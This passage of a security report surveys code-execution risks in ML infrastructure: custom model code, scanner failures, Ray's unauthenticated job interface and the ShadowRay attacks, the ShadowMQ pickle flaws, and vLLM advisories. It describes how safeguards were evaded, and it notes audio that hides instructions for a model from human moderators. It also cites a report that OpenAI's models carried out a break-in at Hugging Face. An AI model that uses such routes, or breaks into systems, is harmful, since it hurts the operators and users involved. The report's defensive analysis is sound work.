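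Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, searched five model-sharing sites for such code. They found it in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The number of new repositories with such code rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025, then fell to 1,258 in August. The count includes any repository with certain tags or file names, and some of those models may load without their custom code.

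The researchers then identified the Python files that could run while a model was loading, 67,009 of 128,487, and checked them with several automatic tools. Bandit found at least one weakness in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but about 78% of its findings concerned a minor style issue. Semgrep found problems in 4.6%, most commonly code that opened pickle or similar files unsafely. A model's author can therefore publish the weights in Safetensors and still use pickle in the custom code.

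These percentages are a better measure of carelessness than of malice, because an author who wants to attack users does not need to leave a weakness in code that the user has already agreed to run. Siddiq and colleagues also tried the scanners that Hugging Face uses, which reported nothing in the code that runs during loading. These scanners mainly examine model files, so they were unlikely to find much in ordinary Python.

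A user who reads the code before trusting it is still at risk, because the author, or an attacker who takes over a respected author's account, can change it later. Pinning the exact revision of the repository prevents silent changes, but it only helps if that revision is harmless.

PyTorch Hub, PyTorch's system for sharing models, loads them from GitHub repositories. All 26 models that Siddiq and colleagues found there rely on custom code. For years, PyTorch would download and run code from an unfamiliar repository after showing only a warning. It now asks the user to confirm first, unless the repository is on a trusted list, according to *pypi torch 2.11.0*.

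### The end of dataset scripts

Many datasets on Hugging Face used to come with a Python script that downloaded the raw files and arranged them into a table. When someone loaded one of these datasets, the Datasets library ran the script on that person's computer. Hugging Face's website also ran the scripts to show previews of the data, until some people began to abuse this. Hugging Face then turned off previews for datasets with scripts while it looked for a lasting solution, according to *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, a thread on the company's forum.

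The library began requiring `trust_remote_code` for scripts, as Transformers did for models. In version 4.0.0, Hugging Face removed both script support and the setting, so users could no longer choose to accept the risk of running scripts.

Some users objected. In August 2025, one asked Hugging Face to bring the setting back, saying that leaving it off by default was a "nice balance". Another reported in the forum thread *Cannot load Conll2003* that they could no longer load a standard dataset for training models to recognise names in text. People who replied suggested using a converted copy, which worked, or going back to version 3.6.0 of the library.

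Hugging Face has since made it easier to manage without scripts. Version 5.0.0 of the library, released by June 2026, has built-in readers for more kinds of data, including the format of the dataset in that thread. Hugging Face also added a reader for records of what AI agents did during a task. Developers can use these records as training data.

A dataset loader that ran remote code was one of two ways into Hugging Face in the July 2026 break-in, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face has closed both. Fortune (2026) attributes the break-in to OpenAI's models.

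A loader can also expose private files without running any code from the dataset. OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026) describes a flaw in Datasets up to version 5.0.0. The library did not properly check the file names listed in a dataset, so a malicious dataset could make it read files elsewhere on the user's computer. Some formats allow references to outside files on purpose. Heber (2026), who runs the organisation behind the scientific data format HDF5, explains that an HDF5 file can refer to data stored outside itself. This is useful within one laboratory, but dangerous for a public service that opens strangers' files and shows them the contents.

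### Can users trust a "safe" setting?

Digregorio and colleagues examined how five frameworks (PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five model-sharing sites protect people who load models. For each way of saving a model, they checked whether the file contained code or only data, and whether it held everything needed to rebuild the model. They then looked closely at two tools advertised as offering both safety and a complete model in one file: Keras's "safe mode" and Skops, a Hugging Face library for saving scikit-learn models.

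Keras and Skops both describe the model's structure in JSON, a text format that cannot run code by itself. But the JSON names the Python objects that the tool should build, so both tools have to check those names as carefully as PyTorch checks the instructions in a pickle file. By studying the source code, the researchers found that both had missed some cases. They found six previously unknown flaws, three in each tool, and every one allowed a malicious model to run code.

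One of the Keras flaws was that safe mode did nothing, without warning, when a user opened a model in an older Keras format. Google's security team, which handles reports for Keras, declined to fix this and told the researchers not to rely on safe mode for that level of protection. In one exchange, the team summed up its view as "models are code". The Keras developers thought it should be fixed and extended safe mode to the older format in version 3.11.3.

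The study did not test Safetensors, and its results are not a good reason to distrust that format. Keras and Skops had security problems because they rebuild whole models from a description, whereas Safetensors only loads weights. The results are evidence against assuming that a file is safe because it uses a data format like JSON.

The researchers also surveyed users, received 62 replies, and counted only the 53 from people who had loaded or shared models. Respondents saw short loading programs that differed in one setting and rated how comfortable they would be running each, from 1 to 10.

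| Setting | Average comfort when off | Average comfort when on | Worried about malicious code when off | Worried when on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

People had reason to feel more comfortable with the settings on, since both reduce the risk. But the Keras setting, which Google's security team would not vouch for, reassured them far more than the PyTorch one. Its name may be part of the reason, since "safe mode" suggests that loading the file is safe, while "weights only" describes what the loader accepts. The programs differed in other ways too. For example, the restricted PyTorch version required users to supply the model's code separately, which may have worried some participants. The survey covered only 53 people, whom the researchers recruited through social media and personal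 contacts, so it can't show how much the name matters.

About three quarters of the group (39 people) said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a site that scans files, such as Hugging Face. To test the scans, the researchers uploaded examples of the six flaws to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the details had become public. Hugging Face combines the results of several scanners into one label. It labelled three examples "Unsafe" and never gave a result for one. It labelled the other two, both in the Skops format, "Safe" because none of the scanners could read that format. It also labelled a harmless Keras model with a small piece of custom code "Unsafe".

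False alarms are common with pickle files as well. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the files that Qin and colleagues studied. It marked 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", but all 21 "unsafe" files were harmless. Picklescan, one of the scanners that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files, or 25.1%. That rate is probably higher than Picklescan's rate across all harmless files, because the 706 were those 21 files and 685 others for which Hugging Face had no valid result. They did not include the thousands that Hugging Face had already marked as safe.

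Most scanners look for suspicious functions, but the same function may be harmless in one model and dangerous in another. Scanners can also miss an attack if they don't support a file's format or if they parse the file differently from the framework that loads it. Qin and colleagues built DITTO, a scanner that examines how a file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. But the researchers assembled the test themselves, and attackers have not yet had much time to adapt to the scanner. Like other scanners and strict loaders, DITTO also can't detect a backdoor in the weights themselves.

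### What a default can do, and what it costs

The loaders now differ in how easily a user can let a stranger's code run.

| Software | What happens by default | How a user can still run the code |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch checkpoints, since version 2.6 | PyTorch rejects functions that are not on its list | Turn off `weights_only` |
| PyTorch Hub, since version 2.11 | PyTorch asks before running code from an unfamiliar repository | Confirm, or mark the repository as trusted |
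| Custom code in Transformers | Transformers refuses to run it | Set `trust_remote_code` to `True` |
| Dataset scripts, since Datasets 4.0.0 | The library does not support them | Install an older version |

A new default mainly protects people who never think about the setting. PyTorch had offered restricted loading since 2022, but users had to know that pickle was dangerous, find the option and turn it on. Version 2.6 made restricted loading the default, so anyone whose code didn't set the option got the protection by upgrading.

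It does much less for people whose programs already specify a setting, and breaking their programs can make things worse. A researcher whose old model stops loading the day before a deadline will probably turn the restriction off and may never turn it back on. When a library's maintainers turn it off, they make the decision for all its users.

A default also doesn't protect people who do not upgrade. Digregorio and colleagues looked at Keras downloads after an important security fix in version 3.9 and found that some versions from 2023 were still downloaded more than most newer ones. Removing a feature can add to this problem, because a user who goes back to Datasets 3.6.0 to load one old dataset will also miss later security fixes, including the one for the file-name flaw.

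PyTorch's gradual approach gave developers time to prepare, but it left the unsafe default in place for more than two years after a safer option became available. Hugging Face could be stricter with datasets partly because it could offer replacements. Most datasets are tables of text, images or sound, and a few standard formats can hold nearly all of them. Once someone converts a dataset, nobody needs its script again.

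The same solution would be much harder for models. A new model design calculates in a new way, so it needs new code, and no list of standard formats can cover designs that don't exist yet. If Hugging Face removed `trust_remote_code` from Transformers, users would have to wait for its developers to review and add each new design. That wait might be reasonable for a company that serves a few well-known models. A researcher who wants to try a design on the day it comes out will run the author's code anyway, and is safest doing so on a machine with no network access or stored keys.

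## Ray: an open interface that its maintainers called a design choice

Ray is a library that spreads a job over many machines. Until recently, an ordinary installation would run code from anyone who could connect to it. Security researchers reported this as a critical vulnerability in 2023. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, replied that Ray was working as designed and that users had to keep strangers off the network. Attackers took over Ray systems at many organisations, in some cases apparently before the report came out. In November 2025, Anyscale added built-in authentication, which checks that a user has permission to connect, but did not turn it on for everyone.

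### Why Ray runs any code it receives

A developer who uses Ray writes a Python program and marks the parts that can run separately. Ray sends those parts to a cluster of computers and collects the results. Ray also has libraries for preparing data, training and tuning models, reinforcement learning, and serving finished models. When Ray joined the PyTorch Foundation, Anyscale's co-founder Robert Nishihara described the goal as making distributed computing "as straightforward as writing Python code".

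Suppose a researcher wants to train a small model with 20 settings. The researcher submits one job, and Ray finds free GPUs, runs the training code once for each setting and returns the results. Ray can't limit the researcher to a list of approved commands, because every project has its own code. The maintainers explain in Ray's *Security* that Ray treats running a tuning experiment and installing malware the same way.

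Users can submit code through the Jobs service or through Ray Client, which connects a program on a laptop to a remote cluster. They can also submit jobs through the dashboard, a web page for monitoring the cluster. Ray uses a version of pickle to move Python objects between machines, so data sent to a cluster can run code. Without authentication, anyone who can reach these services over the network can use every machine in the cluster. Ray also does not isolate jobs from each other, so a malicious job may be able to reach the data and keys of every other job.

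### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In late 2023 the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray. One of them, CVE-2023-48022, was the lack of authentication in the Jobs service, and it has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

Bishop Fox argued that the damage could spread well beyond Ray, because an intruder on a cluster in Amazon's cloud could obtain powerful credentials for the owner's cloud account, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*. Administrators could turn on TLS, which encrypts connections and can require each computer to present a certificate. But Bishop Fox pointed out that they still could not set different permissions for different people, such as full access for one and only a view of the dashboard for another, as SC Media's *New critical Ray AI framework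 vulnerability emerges* reported.

Anyscale (2023) replied on 30 November in *Update on Ray CVEs*. It had fixed four of the five flaws but did not consider the fifth a vulnerability, "or even a bug". It argued mainly that Ray exists to run code sent from other machines, so the security boundary has to be around the whole cluster. It gave the example of a bug that let someone run code by sending the dashboard a malformed request. Anyone able to send that request could already have asked the dashboard to run the same code, so the bug did not let them do anything new.

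Anyscale had considered adding authentication to Ray but decided against it, fearing a "facade of security" in which users would trust it too much and neglect to secure the network around the cluster. According to Oligo Security, which sells protection for running software, Anyscale also thought authentication would be complicated to add and likely to break existing programs. Even so, Anyscale accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer of defence.

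The argument about the boundary is sound if the boundary holds, because a flaw inside it matters little when everyone there already has full control. But Bishop Fox was worried about clusters without an effective boundary, and the maintainers had known for some time that these would exist. An older version of Ray's *Security* acknowledged that running Ray on a secured network "is not always feasible" and described an optional password for one of Ray's components.

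The fear that authentication would give users a false sense of security is harder to judge. Anyscale used authentication on the Ray clusters it hosted for paying customers, so it evidently thought authentication was useful alongside a well-managed network. Users of the free version lacked this protection. There is no evidence that Anyscale withheld it to sell the hosted service, although the difference did give people a reason to buy it.

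### What the "disputed" label did

The official record, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, is labeled "Disputed" and notes Anyscale's position. The label means that someone contests the report. The CVE Program, which assigns CVE numbers, does not decide who is right.

Many companies find vulnerabilities with scanners, which compare installed packages with a list of known flaws. Oligo found that many scanners ignored disputed entries, so a security team could scan a cluster that was open to the internet and see no warning. In 2024, Oligo also found that the flaw was missing from OSV, Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) now lists it as critical and disputed. Red Hat, which sells software for running AI systems, opened a high-severity entry, *Bug 2387122 (CVE-2023-48022)* (2025), in August 2025, about 20 months after the public report.

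Removing the label would not have solved the whole problem. A scanner normally recommends upgrading to a fixed version, and for two years there wasn't one. The record lists versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, but later versions also ran jobs without authentication, so a scanner that followed the record literally would not have flagged them. The danger also depends on the cluster's firewall and settings, which a list of packages doesn't show.

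Bishop Fox (2023) originally swapped CVE-2023-48022 with the number of another Ray flaw and corrected the mistake on 4 December. Some news reports had already used the wrong number, so a reader who looked up CVE-2023-48022 might have found a description of a different problem.

### The ShadowRay attacks

Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers were using the missing authentication to take over Ray clusters, and called the flaw ShadowRay. The oldest sign of an intrusion dated from 5 September 2023, nearly three months before the CVE record came out. The victims included medical companies, video analytics companies and universities.

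Most of the compromised clusters Oligo identified were running cryptocurrency miners or programs that gave an outsider remote control. Mining uses a lot of computing power, and the clusters had expensive GPUs. Oligo also found exposed database passwords, keys to cloud accounts, and tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Attackers had repeatedly copied files of hashed passwords. Some clusters held Hugging Face tokens that would have let an intruder replace a company's published models and thereby reach people who had never used Ray.

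For AI safety, the most serious concern is the intruders' access to models. Oligo observed that they could steal models, interfere with training, or change a running model's answers to users. It showed that they had this access but did not describe a case in which they had altered a model. Cryptocurrency mining is much easier to detect than a small change to training data, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no models were altered.

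OECD's *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024) classed the attacks as an AI incident because harm had occurred, even though Ray's vendor, Anyscale, still disputed the vulnerability. Anyscale responded within a day or so of Oligo's report. In *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024), it called the affected clusters "misconfigured" and released a tool that checks whether an outside server can connect to a cluster. It warned that the tool could miss an open port on some networks and could also flag a properly protected one.

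In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reported a second campaign for Oligo in *ShadowRay 2.0*. A new group was exploiting the same weakness and may have started in September 2024. It used the clusters it had taken over to find and attack others. It also mined cryptocurrency and could flood websites with traffic. Several groups were competing for the same machines and shutting down each other's miners.

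The second group also took database credentials. One server gave access to 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets, which the researchers described as several years of a company's work. Another compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The code-hosting sites GitLab and GitHub removed accounts that the attackers were using to distribute their software, but the attackers had a new account within two hours of GitHub's removal.

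### How firm the numbers are

The published counts differ greatly. Two days after Oligo's first report, the internet-scanning company Censys found 315 exposed dashboards, according to *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024).

| Source | Date | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oligo Security | March 2024 | Compromised servers | "Thousands" |
| Oligo Security | March 2024 | Compromised clusters | "Hundreds" |
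| Censys | March 2024 | Exposed dashboards | 315 |
| Lumelsky and Elbaz | November 2025 | Exposed servers | More than 200,000, or more than 230,000 |

The counts from 2024 may be compatible. A cluster usually has one dashboard and many machines, so a few hundred clusters could contain thousands of servers. But Censys could not tell which versions of Ray it had found, and it saw a login page on 77% of the hosts. Ray's dashboard had no login of its own at the time, so some of those hosts may have had other protection in front of them.

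The figure for 2025 is much less reliable as a measure of harm. It came from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and included some honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed that only a portion of the servers were vulnerable or compromised, but did not say how large that portion was. They also described the increase inconsistently. Their text compares the new total with "a few thousand" servers in 2024, while a chart caption calls it a tenfold rise, which would put the 2024 total at about 20,000.

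Oligo estimated that the machines at risk in the first campaign were worth almost a billion dollars. It mentioned cloud prices of up to $858,480 a year for one machine, and at that price about 1,165 machines would cost a billion dollars a year. The estimate is based on what the hardware would cost to rent, so we can infer little from it about the victims' losses or the attackers' earnings.

Oligo sells a product that detects such attacks, so it benefits when people take them seriously. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack campaigns, gives the same dates, but it draws on Oligo's research and so does not confirm them independently. It is well established that attackers broke into Ray clusters and used them to mine cryptocurrency, since Anyscale did not contest the evidence it received. Nobody has published a reliable count of the victims.

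### Token authentication arrives

Anyscale kept its promise after almost two years. It announced the feature in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), three days after Lumelsky and Elbaz published their report. The change affected almost every part of Ray, so the work had probably begun well before the report.

Each cluster has one token, a long secret that works like a shared password. Every machine in the cluster and every program that connects to it needs a copy, and Ray rejects requests without the token. Saglam called the old arrangement "a missing layer" in Ray's security and promised that the new feature would make "secure-by-default the new norm".

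The post also described authentication in the first release as "opt-out", but users had to turn it on. Nine months later, Saglam (2026) correctly called it "currently opt-in" in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*. The default then began to change in stages.

| Ray version | Release date | Token authentication |
|---|---|---|
| 2.52.0 | 26 November 2025 | Available, but off by default |
| 2.59.0 | 2 October 2026 | On by default for some clusters on a single machine |
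| 2.61 | Planned as of November 2026 | On by default for every cluster |

Version 2.59.0 is the newest release listed on pepy.tech's download statistics page, *ray*. When a Python program starts its own local cluster, this version automatically creates and uses an authentication token. When someone starts a cluster from the command line, Ray turns on authentication only if a token already exists. Otherwise it shows a warning and starts the cluster without protection. Clusters with several machines have the most computing power to steal, but according to Ray's documentation, their operators still have to set up authentication themselves.

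In version 2.61, the command that starts a cluster will fail if there is no token. Operators will still be able to turn authentication off, but they will have to do so on every machine and in every program that connects. The main machine will then log a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster can run code on it. These changes will make it difficult to run an open cluster by accident.

Ray offered authentication before requiring it, which led to another dispute. On the day version 2.52.0 came out, the security company VulnCheck registered a new vulnerability, CVE-2025-34351. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* argued that leaving authentication off by default was the flaw. Six days later the CVE Program had the CVE withdrawn. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) gives two reasons: the report did not identify a valid vulnerability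 under the vendor's own security model, and it conflicted with the earlier, disputed CVE.

In May 2026, GitLab's vulnerability database still listed the withdrawn report as critical, with no solution, for all versions up to 2.52.0. Later versions still left authentication off by default, so upgrading to 2.55.1 would have removed the alert without making the user any safer. Vulnerability databases work best for mistakes that a particular version fixes, and are poorly suited to describing a dangerous setting that the maintainers chose.

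### Was safe deployment the operator's job?

Anyscale had good reasons to place much of the responsibility on operators. The documentation states the danger plainly, and Ray cannot determine whether the network around it is private. Operators who use a token also still have much to secure. Ray stores the token as plain text, it never expires, and other people can intercept it over an unencrypted connection. Anyone with the token has full control, so it does not provide the limited permissions Bishop Fox wanted. The maintainers still tell operators to isolate their clusters and use separate clusters for jobs that must not affect each other.

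However, some of the maintainers' own instructions made isolation less likely. Oligo found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters, encouraged people to expose the dashboard on all of a machine's network connections. A firewall could still block outsiders, but the operator had to know one was needed. Industry experts who spoke to Oligo had not heard of the CVE and did not know that the dashboard could accept jobs.

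Knowing about the danger wasn't always enough. In *Security best practice for ray tune with on-premise cluster*, a thread on Ray's forum, a user with a small GPU cluster knew that any computer able to reach the machines might run code on them. They had already turned off the dashboard and considered setting up a firewall, but they lacked the administrator rights to do so. Ray's documentation divides responsibility between developers, who write the code, and platform providers, who secure the machines. A small laboratory may have no platform provider, or one who has never heard of Ray.

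Even a computer with no service open to the internet could be at risk. Before version 2.52.0, a malicious web page or advertisement could run commands through Ray on a visitor's computer if they used Firefox or Safari. Ray had a check to prevent this, but researchers found a way around it (CVE-2025-62593). In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it. Saglam acknowledged that a token would have stopped this kind of attack. Anyscale's argument from 2023 does not cover this case, because the attacker reached Ray through someone inside the boundary.

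Internet scans find exposed clusters but miss those behind a firewall, so nobody knows what share of all clusters was open. These examples therefore do not show that most operators were careless. There also seems to be no study of whether operators neglect their firewalls after turning on authentication, as Anyscale feared. But that fear was a weak reason to leave authentication off for everyone, since people were already exposing clusters without it.

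Companies that package Ray for others can take over part of the work of securing it. Version 3.0 of Red Hat's AI platform, OpenShift AI, automatically applies network isolation and authentication to every Ray cluster created in it. This suits a company with a central computing team, but it does not help a researcher who installs Ray directly with pip, for whom the library's default matters most.

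Changing the default also creates work for careful operators. Before they upgrade to version 2.61, they will need to distribute the token to every machine and update the programs that connect to the cluster. Some will probably stay on an older version. In the latest quarter covered by pepy.tech, versions 2.56.1 and 2.55.1 had the most downloads, about 14% and 10% of the total. Many of these downloads came from automated systems, and some happened before version 2.59.0 was available, so they are a poor measure of how many clusters are in use. Both versions support token authentication, but operators have to turn it on.

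## vLLM and other inference servers: one flaw copied across projects

Several inference servers accepted messages over the network without checking who had sent them, then unpacked them with pickle, which can run code contained in a message. Ray's maintainers left its interface open on purpose, but the developers of these servers introduced the flaw by mistake, some of them by copying code that contained it. Oligo Security, which had already reported the attacks on Ray, published its findings in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ. Most of the projects had responded by then, but researchers were still finding the same mistake in October 2026.

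### What an inference server handles

An inference server loads a model's weights into GPU memory and keeps them there. It receives users' prompts, which may include private documents, images or recordings, and returns the model's outputs. To use the GPUs efficiently, vLLM processes requests from many users in batches. It also stores intermediate results in a KV cache to avoid processing the same text twice.

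The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so operators split them over several, often in different machines. These machines constantly exchange partial results. Users never see this traffic, and developers want it to be as fast as possible. vLLM handles it with PyTorch's tools, which send messages unencrypted and accept connections without any check.

An attacker who runs code inside the server can reach the weights, every user's prompts and outputs, and any keys stored on the machine. They may also be able to change the model's answers or move on to other machines.

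Even an ordinary bug can leak one user's data to another. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package*, a list of published vLLM flaws, includes an arithmetic error that could put all or part of one user's output into the response to another user in the same batch.

### How ShadowMQ came to light

In 2024 Oligo examined Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications with its Llama models, and noticed that it used a convenience function from ZeroMQ, a popular messaging library. The function receives a message and unpacks it with pickle. Using it is reasonable between trusted programs on a closed network, but Llama Stack used it on unauthenticated connections. The Hacker News (2025) reports two severity scores for the flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10.

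Oligo then looked at other inference servers and found nearly identical code.

| Project | Date of response | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with a format based on JSON |
| vLLM | May 2025 | Relied on a newer engine without the flaw, and left the old one as it was |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | Added a check that the sender holds a secret key |
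| Modular's Max Server | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a format for plain data |
| SGLang | By November 2025 | Acknowledged the problem, but fixed it only in part |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | None by November 2025 | Left this research project vulnerable |

vLLM's maintainers "decided not to fix" the old engine, although Oligo counts the flaw as fixed. Their advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) reproduces, explains that the repair would be invasive and that the engine was already off by default. The flaw affected only operators who still used that engine and split a model over several machines, which the maintainers thought was uncommon. They advised those operators to use a secure network. OSV lists version 0.10.0 as the first without the flaw.

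The maintainers' decision was defensible, since probably few people were at risk and those people could protect themselves by upgrading. But it left the unsafe code public, so other developers could still copy it.

The clearest evidence of copying comes from SGLang, where the vulnerable file began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo also found that Modular had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The evidence for the other projects is weaker. Oligo did not show that vLLM or NVIDIA had copied from Meta, although The Hacker News traces the whole set to Meta's flaw. Oligo may have looked at Meta's code first. Developers could easily have made the same mistake independently, because the function is convenient and, according to Oligo, its documentation has little warning about the danger.

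Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. Other kinds of software also use ZeroMQ, so this is not a count of vulnerable servers. Oligo demonstrated the flaw on NVIDIA's and Modular's software but, unlike in its reports on Ray, did not describe any real attacks.

### The same mistake in 2026

In March 2026, after SGLang's partial fixes, the cloud security company Orca Security reported the same combination of ZeroMQ and pickle in two optional SGLang features. The maintainers had not responded when Orca published its findings, but version 0.5.10 later fixed both features, according to the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that helps researchers and developers handle such reports.

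In May, CERT Coordination Center's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described a feature that, once turned on, accepted these messages on every network connection by default. In July, CERT Coordination Center's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another vulnerability. In both cases, there was no patch and the maintainers had not replied.

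By July, SGLang's developers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack throughout the project, which would fix the cause instead of patching one feature at a time. But the setting that keeps pickle in use was still on by default, so operators had to turn it off. There seems to be no public record of a fix for Sarathi-Serve.

LMCache, which stores intermediate results for vLLM and similar servers, had the same flaw from October 2025, a month before the ShadowMQ report. The security company JFrog disclosed it on 7 October 2026 and gave it a severity score of 9.8. No fixed version existed on that date, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026).

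By default, LMCache's standalone server accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. But the project's own Kubernetes example makes it listen on every network interface. An operator who followed the example would lose that protection, as could happen with Ray's Kubernetes guide.

### How common are such flaws?

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) gives wider context for ShadowMQ. The researchers searched GitHub's security advisory database for terms related to language models and found 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. These covered 133 packages, 84 of which existed mainly to run or manage language models.

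The most common weaknesses were familiar ones. Code injection, in which a program runs an attacker's input as code, appeared 24 times. Unsafe unpacking of data, the weakness behind ShadowMQ, and one type of command injection each appeared 22 times. Of the 162 entries for Python packages, 100 were critical or high in severity, and 30 had no fix when the researchers collected the data.

The researchers found no new kind of coding error specific to language models. Their method made this result likely, because they relied on the advisories' labels from CWE, a catalogue of known software weaknesses. Still, the result suggests that developers could prevent many of these flaws with existing techniques.

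Two of the researchers then classified a random sample of 100 advisories using a list of ten risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. They worked separately, agreed in most cases and settled the rest by discussion. They gave 37 of the advisories more than one label.

| Risk | Meaning | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | A weakness in a model, dataset, tool or dependency | 44 |
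| Excessive agency | A model has too much power to act | 20 |
| Prompt injection | Text given to a model changes its behaviour in unintended ways | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | A system reveals private data | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | A user can exhaust computing power or run up costs | 17 |
| Improper output handling | A program uses a model's output without checking it | 12 |

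The supply chain label can also apply to a vulnerable library that other systems depend on, so the figure of 44 does not mean that attackers tampered with 44 packages. The sample includes only published flaws that matched the researchers' keywords, and projects that look harder for flaws will publish more of them. The sample is therefore weak evidence of how many flaws remain or how often attackers use them.

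### Why a list of packages misses copied code

Scanners like those that ignored Ray's disputed flaw rely on an inventory of installed packages. GitHub's advisories identify a flaw by package name and version range, so these scanners can detect it when a program installs the vulnerable package as a dependency.

Matching security advisories against a software inventory fails when a developer copies a file from one project into another. Suppose a company ran SGLang in May 2025 but did not have vLLM installed. Its inventory would list SGLang, but the new advisory would name vLLM, so a scanner would find no match. The company would get no alert, even though it was running code adapted from the vulnerable file.

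Fixes to the original code don't automatically reach copies either. When maintainers fix a flaw in a package, developers whose programs depend on it can get the fix by upgrading. A developer who copied the code has to hear about the flaw, remember where the copy is and repair it by hand. If nobody registers a separate CVE for the copy, a scanner has no CVE to match it against, even with a complete inventory. Oligo calls known flaws without a CVE "shadow vulnerabilities".

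Shifat and colleagues consider tools that examine the code itself an important addition to advisories. These tools can search for a dangerous function or for code that resembles a known vulnerable file. A search for the ZeroMQ function would have found many cases of ShadowMQ, but it would miss code that combines ZeroMQ and pickle without that function. Oligo adds that AI coding tools tend to repeat common examples, safe or unsafe. Code that spreads this way would have no comment naming its source.

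Copying code, like pinning a version, protects against a malicious new release of the original package, because the release does not change the copied file. But developers who copy code become responsible for maintaining it.

### How vLLM handles reports

People report vLLM flaws privately through GitHub. According to vLLM's *Vulnerability Management*, the reports go to Simon Mo, Russell Bryant, Juan Pérez de Algaba and Huzaifa Sidhpurwala. They assess each report, work with the maintainers on a fix and write the advisory. In August 2025, Bryant and Sidhpurwala had Red Hat email addresses. Red Hat sells products that include vLLM, so it has a commercial reason to pay for security work that also benefits other users.

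Under vLLM's *Security Policy*, developers prepare fixes for critical and high-severity flaws in private. They fix less serious ones in public because more people can then review the change, and because these flaws should not let anyone run code or steal much data. Anyone watching the project may therefore learn how to crash the server before a fixed version is available.

The vLLM project tells some organisations about serious flaws early, typically a few days before the release. *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project* (Sidhpurwala, 2025) announced this arrangement, which was then open only to distributors of open-source operating systems. Now organisations that ship or use vLLM can apply if they have a substantial deployment of their own, have an established security team with compliance procedures, or regularly contribute to the project. The vLLM team decides case by case.

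A large cloud company can use those days to protect its customers before attackers know about the flaw, but a university laboratory will probably find out when everyone else does. Telling every user early would defeat the purpose, though, because attackers could join the list too.

AI may make this secrecy less useful. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes another open-source developer, Jeremy Stanley, who was tempted to stop handling AI-discovered flaws in private. Stanley reasoned that such reports were becoming too numerous and that other people could easily find the same flaws with AI. Coopersmith also points to similar views among maintainers of the Linux kernel and of software for internet domain names. vLLM still keeps its most serious fixes private until release.

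vLLM sets no deadline for fixing a flaw. Its team promises to minimise the time between any public disclosure and a fixed release, and the project's two-week release cycle means that a finished fix need not wait long. But the public advisories mostly omit the date of the original report, so they are a poor guide to how long users were at risk.

### The most serious flaws of 2026

The most serious vLLM advisory of 2026 concerned models that accept video. An attacker could run code on the server without logging in by sending it a link to a malicious video. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) gives the flaw, CVE-2026-22778, a severity score of 9.8. The flaw affected versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, published on 2 February. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* also rates it critical because an attacker could take over the whole system without help from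 a user.

The attack combined a vLLM error message that leaked information with a flaw in video software that vLLM depends on. GitLab notes that servers not running a video model were safe. The first fix cleaned up error messages in only one part of vLLM. Other parts could still leak the same information, so the project had to publish another advisory.

In June, GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) described a way to use a vLLM server without its API key. The security company X41 found the flaw during a source code audit. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives it a score of 9.1 and says every version from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0 was affected. This flaw also came partly from software underneath vLLM, in this case the web server.

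GitLab's list had 37 entries for 2026 by October, including two for the same flaw. About half described ways to crash or overload the server. Several others could undermine a safety check:

- An operator could pin a model to a version they had reviewed, but vLLM might still load some of its code or weights from another version.
- vLLM could mix the channels of an audio file differently from an ordinary player, so a recording could contain instructions for the model that a human moderator would not hear.
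- In a flaw from 2025, vLLM could run a model author's code even when the user had set `trust_remote_code` to `False`.

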